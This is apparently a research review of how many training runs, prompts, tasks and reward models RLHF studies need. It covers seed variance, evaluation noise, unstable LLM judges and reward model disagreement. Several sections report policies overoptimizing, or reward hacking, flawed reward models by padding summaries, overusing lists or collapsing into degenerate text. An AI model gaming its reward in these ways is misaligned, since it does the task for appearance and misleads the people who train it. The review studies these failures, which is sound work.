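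Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded that few researchers had adopted rigorous methods because of the computation required. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, and used the results as ground truth for checking smaller simulated studies. When they weighted all tasks equally, bootstrap intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs per task. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

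These numbers are much higher than the Atari ones, probably in part because the task was harder. They wanted to rank eight algorithms at once, and used the ordinary mean so that failed runs would count. They advise researchers to rely less on rankings and to test how a method works, which can sometimes be done within a single run. For a reward model ensemble, one could check whether the responses its members disagree on are the ones the gold model scores poorly.

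At least one team working on a fix for flawed rewards has followed the statistical advice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method called PBRR in four simulated environments. The team ran three seeds, then added six more for each of five methods, and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. Some comparisons were still not statistically significant, but from the second round of feedback onward, PBRR matched or beat every baseline in all four environments. The consistency across environments is useful evidence, but consistency across rounds adds little because each round continues the same runs.

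By 2026 the standard advice was blunt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

### Why RLHF might behave the same way

In any kind of training, the number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the gain relative to the spread between runs. At the spread reported in *What Broke & Why*, for instance, detecting a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning on a language model would take about 99 runs per recipe. Whether RLHF runs vary as much as runs in games and robotics is still an open question.

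Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare trained agents to laboratory rats, which differ by both nature and nurture. An agent's nature is its random starting weights, and its nurture is the data it trains on. Because an agent generates its own data, what it learns early affects what it can learn later. This is also true of an RLHF policy.

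In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much results vary between runs by training PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 robot tasks. They also ran supervised training on two image-recognition datasets, where the middle 90 percent of runs spanned at most 5 percent of the possible range. PPO varied far more on many tasks. When the agent had to swing up a pendulum, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed and most of the others did well. A standard deviation describes such results badly because hardly any run is near the average.

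Overoptimization could produce the same two clusters. Once a policy samples a kind of response that the reward model overrates, PPO makes that kind more likely, so the policy samples it more often and learns it faster. If some runs sample such responses early and others never do, their final gold scores will be far apart, and the result of a three-run comparison will depend mostly on how many runs of each recipe happened to sample them.

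RLHF also has a source of variation that these benchmarks lack, because retraining the reward model changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. HalfCheetah's reward is the same formula in every run.

### Why it might not

Many failures in deep reinforcement learning happen because an agent with random weights never discovers the behavior that earns reward, as the failed pendulum runs suggest. An RLHF policy, by contrast, starts from a pretrained language model that already writes good responses. In studies like that of Coste and colleagues, all policies also start from the same weights, which removes most of what Patterson and colleagues call "nature".

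The feedback loop is also shorter in RLHF. A robot's early stumble changes every position it reaches afterward, often over a thousand steps. In the usual RLHF setup, an episode is one response to one prompt, and the prompts come from a fixed list, so a bad response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Each update also averages over many responses, which reduces the effect of chance in any single one. Some feedback remains, because each word affects the words after it and each update affects later responses.

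RLHF training is often short, which gives small differences less time to grow. This is less reassuring for studies of overoptimization, in which researchers deliberately train past the point where a developer would stop.

Finally, a KL penalty pulls every run toward the same starting model, but how tightly it holds the runs together depends on how far the policies move. Suppose two policies each stay within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the starting model, and the gold score runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality implies that their average gold scores can differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This limit is 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and reaches 1, the full range of the score, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Studies of overoptimization routinely go far beyond a KL divergence of 0.5, where the inequality no longer limits the difference between runs.

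A weak penalty may still keep runs close together in practice, even where the inequality doesn't guarantee it. But the penalty can differ between the fix and the baseline. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty only one twentieth as large with ensembles as with a single reward model. The policies trained with the fix could therefore drift further apart than the baseline policies, so measuring only the baseline's spread could underestimate the number of runs the comparison needs.

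## The case that the test, more than the training run, is the weak point

Each score comes from a limited set of prompts, and many published gains are smaller than the error this causes. The arguments for few runs and for many runs both concern a different source of error, which is how scores vary when someone retrains a model. On the view that the test is the weak point, researchers should use larger tests and more tasks before they add training seeds.

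*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compares methods for training a model directly on preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the paper's own method won 20.9 percent of comparisons and a rival called SimPO won 20.8 percent, with errors of 1.3 and 1.2 points. That 0.1-point lead is no evidence that either method is better. The 2.3-point lead after an adjustment for response length is more interesting.

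### How large the error is

Suppose a policy wins on a proportion $p$ of $n$ unrelated prompts. The standard error of its win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 prompts and about 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. If two models answer separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and the gap must be about twice that error to be significant.

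| Test | Prompts | Standard error at 50% | Smallest significant gap, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 30 | 9.1 points | 25 points |
| HumanEval, programming problems | 164 | 3.9 | 11 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| A set of 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

For gold reward scores, which aren't wins and losses, the standard deviation of the scores across prompts replaces $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

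Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this approach by treating a test's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions it could have included. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are unreliable for small tests. For example, a model that fails all 30 questions on a test gets a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

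Some of the error comes from which prompts are in the test, and some from which responses the model samples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

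### Using the same prompts for both models

A comparison can be much more precise than the table suggests if both policies answer the same prompts. A hard prompt then tends to lower both scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If $A$ and $B$ are the two policies' scores on a prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

so the more the policies agree about which prompts are hard, the smaller the error.

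Suppose a baseline responds well to 500 of 1,000 prompts and a fix responds well to 530. If they answer separate sets of prompts, the standard error of this 3-point gap is 2.2 points, and the gap is not significant. Now suppose they answer the same prompts and their results differ on only 150, with the fix ahead on 90 and the baseline ahead on 60. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the same gap is significant. If their results differed on 500 prompts, using the same prompts would not reduce the standard error.

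Miller recommends paired analysis for this reason, but in his worked example he says that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance by a third, when it reduces it by half. Correcting this error lowers his estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap 80 percent of the time from about 969 to about 730. Both numbers assume no prediction noise. If each model gives one sampled answer per question, marked right or wrong, Miller's formula gives about 3,600 questions. With ten answers per question, it gives about 1,000.

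Wang's figures for HumanEval show a similar benefit. Pairing lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Neither step requires extra training, which is the best argument for improving the test first.

Test error also helps separate the differences within a paper that are probably real from those that could be noise. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly trains a model on preferences among its own responses and a stronger model's. Each setting was run once. Three simplified versions scored 6 to 10 points below the full method on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the number of responses sampled per prompt moved the score by at most 2.1 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the standard error of the difference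 between two scores is roughly 2.5 points if results aren't paired by prompt. The test was therefore large enough to detect the losses from simplifying the method, but too small to show which number of responses was best.

### Prompts that belong together

The formula also assumes that prompts are unrelated. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller treats each group of related questions as a cluster and adds the correlations within clusters to the variance. For clusters of $m$ questions with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

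In results from Anthropic's models, this correction raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An error three times as large means the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

RLHF evaluations can have clusters too. Ten sampled responses to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent results, and ten questions about the same document are not independent of each other either. Researchers should average within each prompt or document before calculating the error. Corrections like these can cast doubt on rankings that look settled. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

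### Retesting published gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested how well published gains hold up under a standard evaluation. It covered mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the answers, so it involved no reward model trained on preferences. The study used finished models without retraining them, and its seeds controlled how those models sampled their answers.

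They first evaluated nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three tests, using 20 seeds for each model. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, though most in their main results are smaller, usually 2 to 7 points on the 30-question AIME'24 and under 2 on the 500-question MATH500. They then compared more models using the same software and hardware, with ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table gives some of the average scores.

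| Model | Training added | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** | baseline | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math 7B** | baseline | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
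| Oat-Zero | reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B Instruct** | baseline | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several tests almost entirely disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that among the reinforcement learning methods applied to R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from Qwen's base models, and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave large gains that carried over to newer questions. Oat-Zero, by contrast, gained 7 points on AIME'24 but almost nothing on the next year's contest.

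Some of their negative verdicts are stricter than the variation between seeds alone justifies. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but its 6.0-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two ten-seed averages. They name no significance test and seem to have compared gains with the spread of scores from single evaluations, which is wider than the standard error of an average.

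On the other hand, rerunning a model on the same questions does not measure data noise. For the R1-Distill baseline on AIME'24, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points, but the formula gives a total error of 8.3. Together, these imply data noise of about 6.7 points, which more evaluation seeds would not reduce. A paired, question-by-question analysis would show how much of that noise cancels between STILL-3 and the baseline.

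### Judges that change their verdicts

Win rates in RLHF studies often depend on a language model judge, which, unlike a program that checks mathematical answers, may give different verdicts on the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order was random, so verdicts should be more stable when one answer is clearly better. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three larger open models judge chatbot conversations three times. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

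If each prompt gets one verdict, the standard error formula already includes the judge's randomness. But random flips also pull win rates toward 50 percent. Suppose a fix would win 60 percent of comparisons if the judge always gave its majority verdict. If 13.6 percent of verdicts flip at random, the expected win rate is 57.3 percent. The lead over 50 percent shrinks by about a quarter while the standard error hardly changes, so detecting the lead takes nearly twice as many prompts.

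Repeating the judgement helps. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time. But when new prompts are available, judging 11 different prompts once each usually gives a more precise win rate, because it also reduces data noise.

Adding prompts doesn't average out the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that, on a safety test, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent. That estimate is for a model's overall safety score. When one judge scores both a fix and a baseline, its general strictness affects both scores and largely cancels out, but any bias toward one policy's style remains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge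 Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge generally gives a biased score, and that correcting it requires a set of human-labeled examples.

### Tasks as a sample

Researchers usually want to claim that a fix works for RLHF in general, so the number of tasks they test is also a sample size. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to tasks, so if a fix works on summarization and one dialogue dataset, the evidence supports a claim about those two.

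Suppose the gain is 6 points on summarization and 2 on dialogue, both measured perfectly. The average gain is 4 points, with a standard error across tasks of 2. With only two tasks, a standard 95 percent interval for the average gain on similar tasks runs from −21 to +29 points. Nobody chooses tasks at random, so this interval is only a rough guide, but it shows that results on two tasks are weak evidence about a third.

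Spreading the same number of prompts over more tasks can therefore estimate the average gain across tasks more precisely than testing one task thoroughly. Suppose the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the policies' results differ on 15 percent of prompts, as in the earlier example. With 1,000 prompts from one task, the estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points. With 200 prompts from each of five tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points.

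In RLHF, however, a new task often requires new preference data, a new reward model and a new policy, so it takes as many resources as another full training run. In those cases, the new task also tests whether the earlier result replicates.

Averaging several benchmarks may add little evidence when scores on one change much more than scores on the rest. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of ways to collect preference data, score changes on AlpacaEval 2 were about ten times as large as those on the other benchmarks, so the average mostly reflected AlpacaEval 2. Reporting each task separately avoids this problem.

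The choice of base model limits a claim in the same way. The published results for Direct Nash Optimization's practical version came from one base model until Tsai and colleagues tried two others. The method raised the win rate from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for one and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for the other.

### The next training run

The main objection to putting the test first is that even a perfect test removes only evaluation noise, which Lambert distinguishes from variation in training. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software problems. Pairing gave one run a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That is strong evidence that this run produced better models than the other, but its recipe might lose if both recipes were run again.

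Wang also compared pairs of models whose training differed only in the seed. On one question-answering test, these pairs showed significant differences more often than chance in the test would explain, so the models themselves really were different.

A larger test makes this mistake more likely when each recipe has only one run. Suppose two recipes are equally good, but their runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the standard error of the measured gap is 1.2 points, a test that ignores training variation will find a significant difference 44 percent of the time. Enlarging the test until the standard error is 0.5 points raises that to 73 percent, because the test becomes better at detecting the chance difference between the two runs. Whether to add prompts or seeds first therefore depends on how much RLHF training varies between runs, starting with the reward model.

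## Whether reward models trained on the same data agree

If a fix works with one reward model, whether it works with others depends on how much reward models vary when researchers retrain them on the same data with a new seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a large scale and found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy often pick different responses. A study that uses one reward model therefore provides only one test of a fix.

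### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The team pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

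Two of the study's three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, had human preference data. The third was writing news summaries that don't contradict the article. Its reward models learned from pairs of texts labeled for whether one follows from the other, rather than from preferences.

The 25 models in each group had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. For the two preference tasks, the researchers also checked how often two reward models ranked the same response highest among 16 sampled responses.

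| Task | Model size | Held-out accuracy | Same top choice, same pretraining | Same top choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220M | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770M | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
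| Assistant replies | 3B | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time at every size. Changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the choice 30 to 45 percent of the time. The models still agreed much more often than random picks, which would match about 6 percent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but two fine-tunings of the same pretrained model agreed less often as size increased.

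Disagreement between reward models also grew during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how the reward models ranked them. Some of the increase may have other causes. The comparison included the reward model that the policy was learning to exploit, and a trained policy's five summaries may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

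### Why equal accuracy allows different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified when it reliably produces models that do well on data like the training data but behave differently from one another on other data. Many scoring rules fit the preference pairs about equally well, and the seed affects which one the reward model learns.

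Suppose the better summary in each training pair is usually both longer and more complete. One reward model might learn to score completeness and another length. Both would predict held-out preferences well, because length and completeness are correlated there too. A policy trained against the second model then learns to pad its summaries, which makes them longer but not more complete. The two models disagree about these padded summaries, which neither was trained on.

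Accuracy doesn't show whether two reward models agree, because it doesn't show which pairs each one gets wrong. Two models that are each right on 71.4 percent of pairs might agree on every pair, or on as few as 43 percent. A small spread in accuracy is therefore no evidence that one reward model can replace another. Similarly, Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict which of their reward models would overoptimize.

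### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Two reward models can choose different responses without disagreeing much, since the best two of 16 may be almost equally good. The scores that other reward models give the chosen response are more informative. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above the average summary. Models that shared its pretraining scored the same picks 1.96 points above average, and models from other pretraining runs scored them 1.68 points above.

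Almost a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when reward models from other pretraining runs scored the outputs. Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced nearly half of that loss. That share was only about a quarter for the 220-million-parameter models. On assistant replies, it also grew with model size, from about 36 to 59 percent.

This trend is useful to RLHF researchers, who can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. If it continues in larger models, retraining only the reward model would reveal more of the total variation than it did in the small T5 models, though it would still miss the variation that comes from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models, so other teams can vary the pretraining seed too, at least with T5.

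*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the study by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, describes best-of-n as favoring responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree. For the largest summarization models, the gap between a model's score for its own picks and the scores from models with other pretrainings rose from 0.15 points with two responses to 0.53 with 64. But in both cases, the gain measured by the other models was about 76 percent of the gain measured by the model that made the picks. Best-of-n seems to have magnified an existing disagreement, while the falling rank correlations suggest that RLHF also led the policy to responses on which the models disagreed more.

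### What ensembles removed

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a *fine-tune ensemble* share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the study by Coste and colleagues. Members of a *pretrain ensemble* each come from a different pretraining run.

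The researchers used the largest reward models they tested to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, averaging the members' scores in each ensemble. The chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy on 90 percent of prompts with pretrain ensembles, 87.3 percent with fine-tune ensembles and 85.3 percent with single reward models. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the figures were 81.6, 80.5 and 77.9 percent. An 11-billion-parameter T5 reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have made the same mistakes.

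The team therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data. Single reward models did significantly worse on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles beat fine-tune ensembles significantly on summaries (p < 0.001) but not on assistant replies. These p-values come from a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels, much like re-splitting the ten runs of Henderson and colleagues.

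The paper doesn't say whether the test shuffled results for individual prompts or for whole ensembles. Only shuffling whole ensembles would test whether newly trained ensembles would also win.

The reported p-value is so small that the unit of analysis was probably the prompt. Twenty-five reward models make at most five non-overlapping ensembles of each kind, and a permutation test comparing five ensembles with five others can't give a p-value below about 0.008. The result is therefore good evidence about these ensembles but weaker evidence about what another five pretraining runs would produce.

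The RLHF results also support ensembles over single reward models more clearly than they support one kind of ensemble over the other. On summaries, with the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, policies trained against single models received an average reward of 1.73 from the 11-billion-parameter judge. When ensembles averaged their members' scores, the figure was 2.36 for fine-tune ensembles and 2.37 for pretrain ensembles. When they used the median, the figures were 2.21 and 2.43. The advantage of varying the pretraining was therefore 0.01 points with averaging and 0.22 with the median.

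### Why the verdict was less favorable

Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. With 220-million-parameter reward models, cutting the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's reward on summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.37 to −0.82 for pretrain ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

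Several differences in design help explain this. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the preference data and to score the final policies. If that model scored longer responses higher, for example, the proxies would learn the same bias and the final scores would reward it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the first two tasks and checked the policies' responses for odd patterns. They also measured more overoptimization during RLHF with their second judge, PaLM 2, than with the judge trained on the same preferences.

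They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL penalty. Coste and colleagues instead measured the tradeoff at different points within a training run. A policy partway through training may not yet exploit all the errors it could at that distance from the starting model.

Varying both seeds also showed which errors an ensemble can cancel. Averaging several fine-tunings of one pretrained model cancels only errors that differ between fine-tunings. Averaging across pretrainings can also cancel errors specific to one pretraining. Neither cancels an error that every model learns from the data. The researchers found five habits that survived in policies trained against pretrain ensembles:

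- On assistant replies, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and rejected responses in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- Those summaries also copied longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
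- News summaries also left out more numbers, so there was less in them to get wrong.

List use rose to about half in the policies trained against three of the five individual reward models, so the problem would have been worse in a study that happened to use one of those three than in a study that used one of the others. Averaging didn't help because enough of the models rewarded lists to raise the average.

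Adding more reward models to an ensemble would not necessarily solve the problem. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but far from it they can be wrong with high confidence. RLHF moves the policy into that region, where every member may extrapolate the same pattern too far. A fix that relies on disagreement between reward models cannot detect an error they all share.

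### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured disagreement after a much more limited kind of retraining. Their *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten independently trained reward models gave the same response noticeably different scores. Their *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports matching figures and describes how they made the models. The two papers appear to use the same ensemble, so they provide only one measurement.

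The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, with a single reward head on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public sources. They then froze the network, attached nine more heads and trained only the heads. The ten "models" differ only in their final layers, which have 2,048 numbers each.

The team scored pairs of accepted and rejected responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20. They calculated the variance across the ten heads for the accepted response's score and for the gap between the accepted and rejected scores.

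| Type of prompt | Average variance of the score | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, but most of this disagreement is an offset that doesn't change which response wins. Some heads give both responses higher scores than other heads do. If the heads' errors on the two responses were unrelated, the gap between their scores would have about twice the variance of a single score, but it has far less. Assuming the rejected responses' scores vary as much as the accepted ones', the offset accounts for about 72 percent of the variance on chat and 99 percent on reasoning.

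The remaining variance matters most when the two responses' average scores are close. On chat prompts, the gap between the two scores had a median variance of 1.38 across heads, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Almost all the heads would rank a pair the same way if their average gap were 3 points, but about a third would reverse the ranking if it were 0.5. Full retraining would probably produce more disagreement about rankings, since these heads all use the same frozen representation.

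Offsets can still make an ensemble behave like a single reward model. If one of five members scores everything several points lower than the rest, the worst-case rule will select only that member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty during reward model training that kept each pair's scores centered near zero.

The 2025 paper also tested a fix that penalizes the policy more for drifting on responses where the heads disagree. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the fix. The average true reward, as scored by a larger reward model, didn't differ significantly. But with the fix, the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 percent.

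A small study could easily have missed this benefit, because with five runs per method, the variance ratio of 6.3 would fall just short of significance in a one-sided test. However, all 160 policies used the same ten heads, so the experiment has the same limitation as the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues.

In the 2024 paper, Banerjee and colleagues also tested UWO, one of the two cautious rules that did well in Coste and colleagues' experiments, with a 20-member ensemble and a 7-billion-parameter policy. At the loosest limit on drift, the probability of ending up worse than the starting policy was 62.3 percent with the UWO penalty and 64.3 percent without it. The advantage that Coste and colleagues found for caution under PPO may therefore depend on the reward models, the policy or the penalty's weight.

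### Evidence from current reward models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, using five seeds and tested it on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (2025). Training updated only small matrices added to the network, a common way to save memory. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.011 across seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviations for the six category scores were higher, ranging from 0.019 for factual accuracy to 0.072 for "Ties", which tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality.

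The researchers then trained five more times with the seed fixed at 42, which left hardware and software effects as the only sources of variation. The standard deviation for Ties dropped to 0.008, so most of the earlier variation had come from the seed.

Fixing the seed also gave misleading safety results. The five repeats with seed 42 improved on the starting model's safety score by an average of 0.546, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Across the five different seeds, the average improvement was 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Seed 42 reliably produced a model that was unusually good at safety, so a team that repeated only that seed would have reported a precise figure about 0.09 above the average across the five seeds.

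Benchmark scores imperfectly predict what a policy will learn. In *RewardBench 2*, four reward models with benchmark scores from 60.0 to 68.7 produced PPO policies whose average scores differed by less than a point. Other reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but worse in PPO. The reward models differed in starting model, training data or settings, not only in seed, so the comparison doesn't measure seed variance.

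No 2026 study seems to have repeated Eisenstein and colleagues' agreement measurements with current reward models. It is therefore unknown how often two such models would choose different responses, even when their overall scores are close. A team that has already trained reward models with several seeds could measure this with little extra work, because the models only need to score the same set of sampled responses.

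## How much policy training runs differ

Policy training adds random variation beyond that from retraining the reward model. Huang and colleagues repeated everything after pretraining with four seeds at each of three model sizes, and they published their failed runs as well as their successful ones. At the smallest size, two of the four policies overoptimized badly.

### Two runs out of four

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO at every size. GPT-3.5 then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

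The reward models' accuracy did not reveal how much the policies would differ. Its standard deviation across the four seeds was only 0.2 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 0.3 at 2.8 billion and 0.4 at 6.9 billion. But two of the 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 responses. GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. In one example, the policy wrote a summary without spaces between the words.

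PPO had still worked as intended, since both runs finished with a higher training objective. With the KL penalty set at 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, or about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores on validation data. The reward model must have overrated these summaries by enough to offset that penalty. Ranking the runs by training reward would have put the worst policies first.

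A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. Suppose the four win rates had been 15, 17, 45 and 47 percent. The mean would be 31 and the standard deviation 17, but every run would be at least 14 points from the mean. It is more informative to say that two of the four runs collapsed, although with so few runs, a standard 95 percent interval for the collapse rate is 7 to 93 percent. Huang and colleagues describe overoptimization only at the smallest size, but if size made no difference, two collapses among the 12 runs would both occur at that size by chance about 9 percent of the time.

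If half of all runs collapse with or without a fix, then comparing one run of each recipe will make the fix look like a complete success a quarter of the time, because the baseline run will collapse and the run with the fix won't.

Each seed had its own fine-tuned model, reward model and policy run, so the results don't show which stage caused the collapses. The reward model is a plausible cause, since Coste and colleagues found that changing only a reward model's seed could change whether it led to overoptimization. A flawed reward model could also affect training in two ways, because Huang and colleagues used it to initialize PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. But PPO can also fail by chance with a fixed reward function, as it did in Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum runs.

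Huang and colleagues released the checkpoints for every seed, so another team could tell these explanations apart by training four new policies against each of the four 1-billion-parameter reward models. Most of the collapses would involve the same one or two reward models if the reward model were responsible, but would be spread across all four if PPO were.

Two features of the setup probably made collapse more likely than elsewhere. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the larger ones. OpenAI had also searched for a good learning rate at each stage in the original study, but the team reproducing it chose not to.

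### Recent runs with verifiable rewards

In 2026, several teams repeated policy training with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by running tests or checking answers. These experiments help show how much the policy stage varies when the reward stays the same, although they are not RLHF because they have no reward model trained on preferences.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* covered programming problems and *MLToolBench* covered machine learning work. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software and carry out tasks in a terminal. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. The table gives standard deviations between runs, in percentage points.

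| Verifiable-reward study | Model size | Runs per recipe | Overall score | Most variable part reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | 3 | 0.7–1.0 | not given |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | 3 | 0.2–0.5 | 3.3 (incorrect programs, hard problems) |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8B | 3 near-copies | 0.8 | 2.6 (terminal tasks) |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 (a 125-question test) |
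| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 3 | 0.6–1.0 | 1.0 (unfamiliar tasks) |

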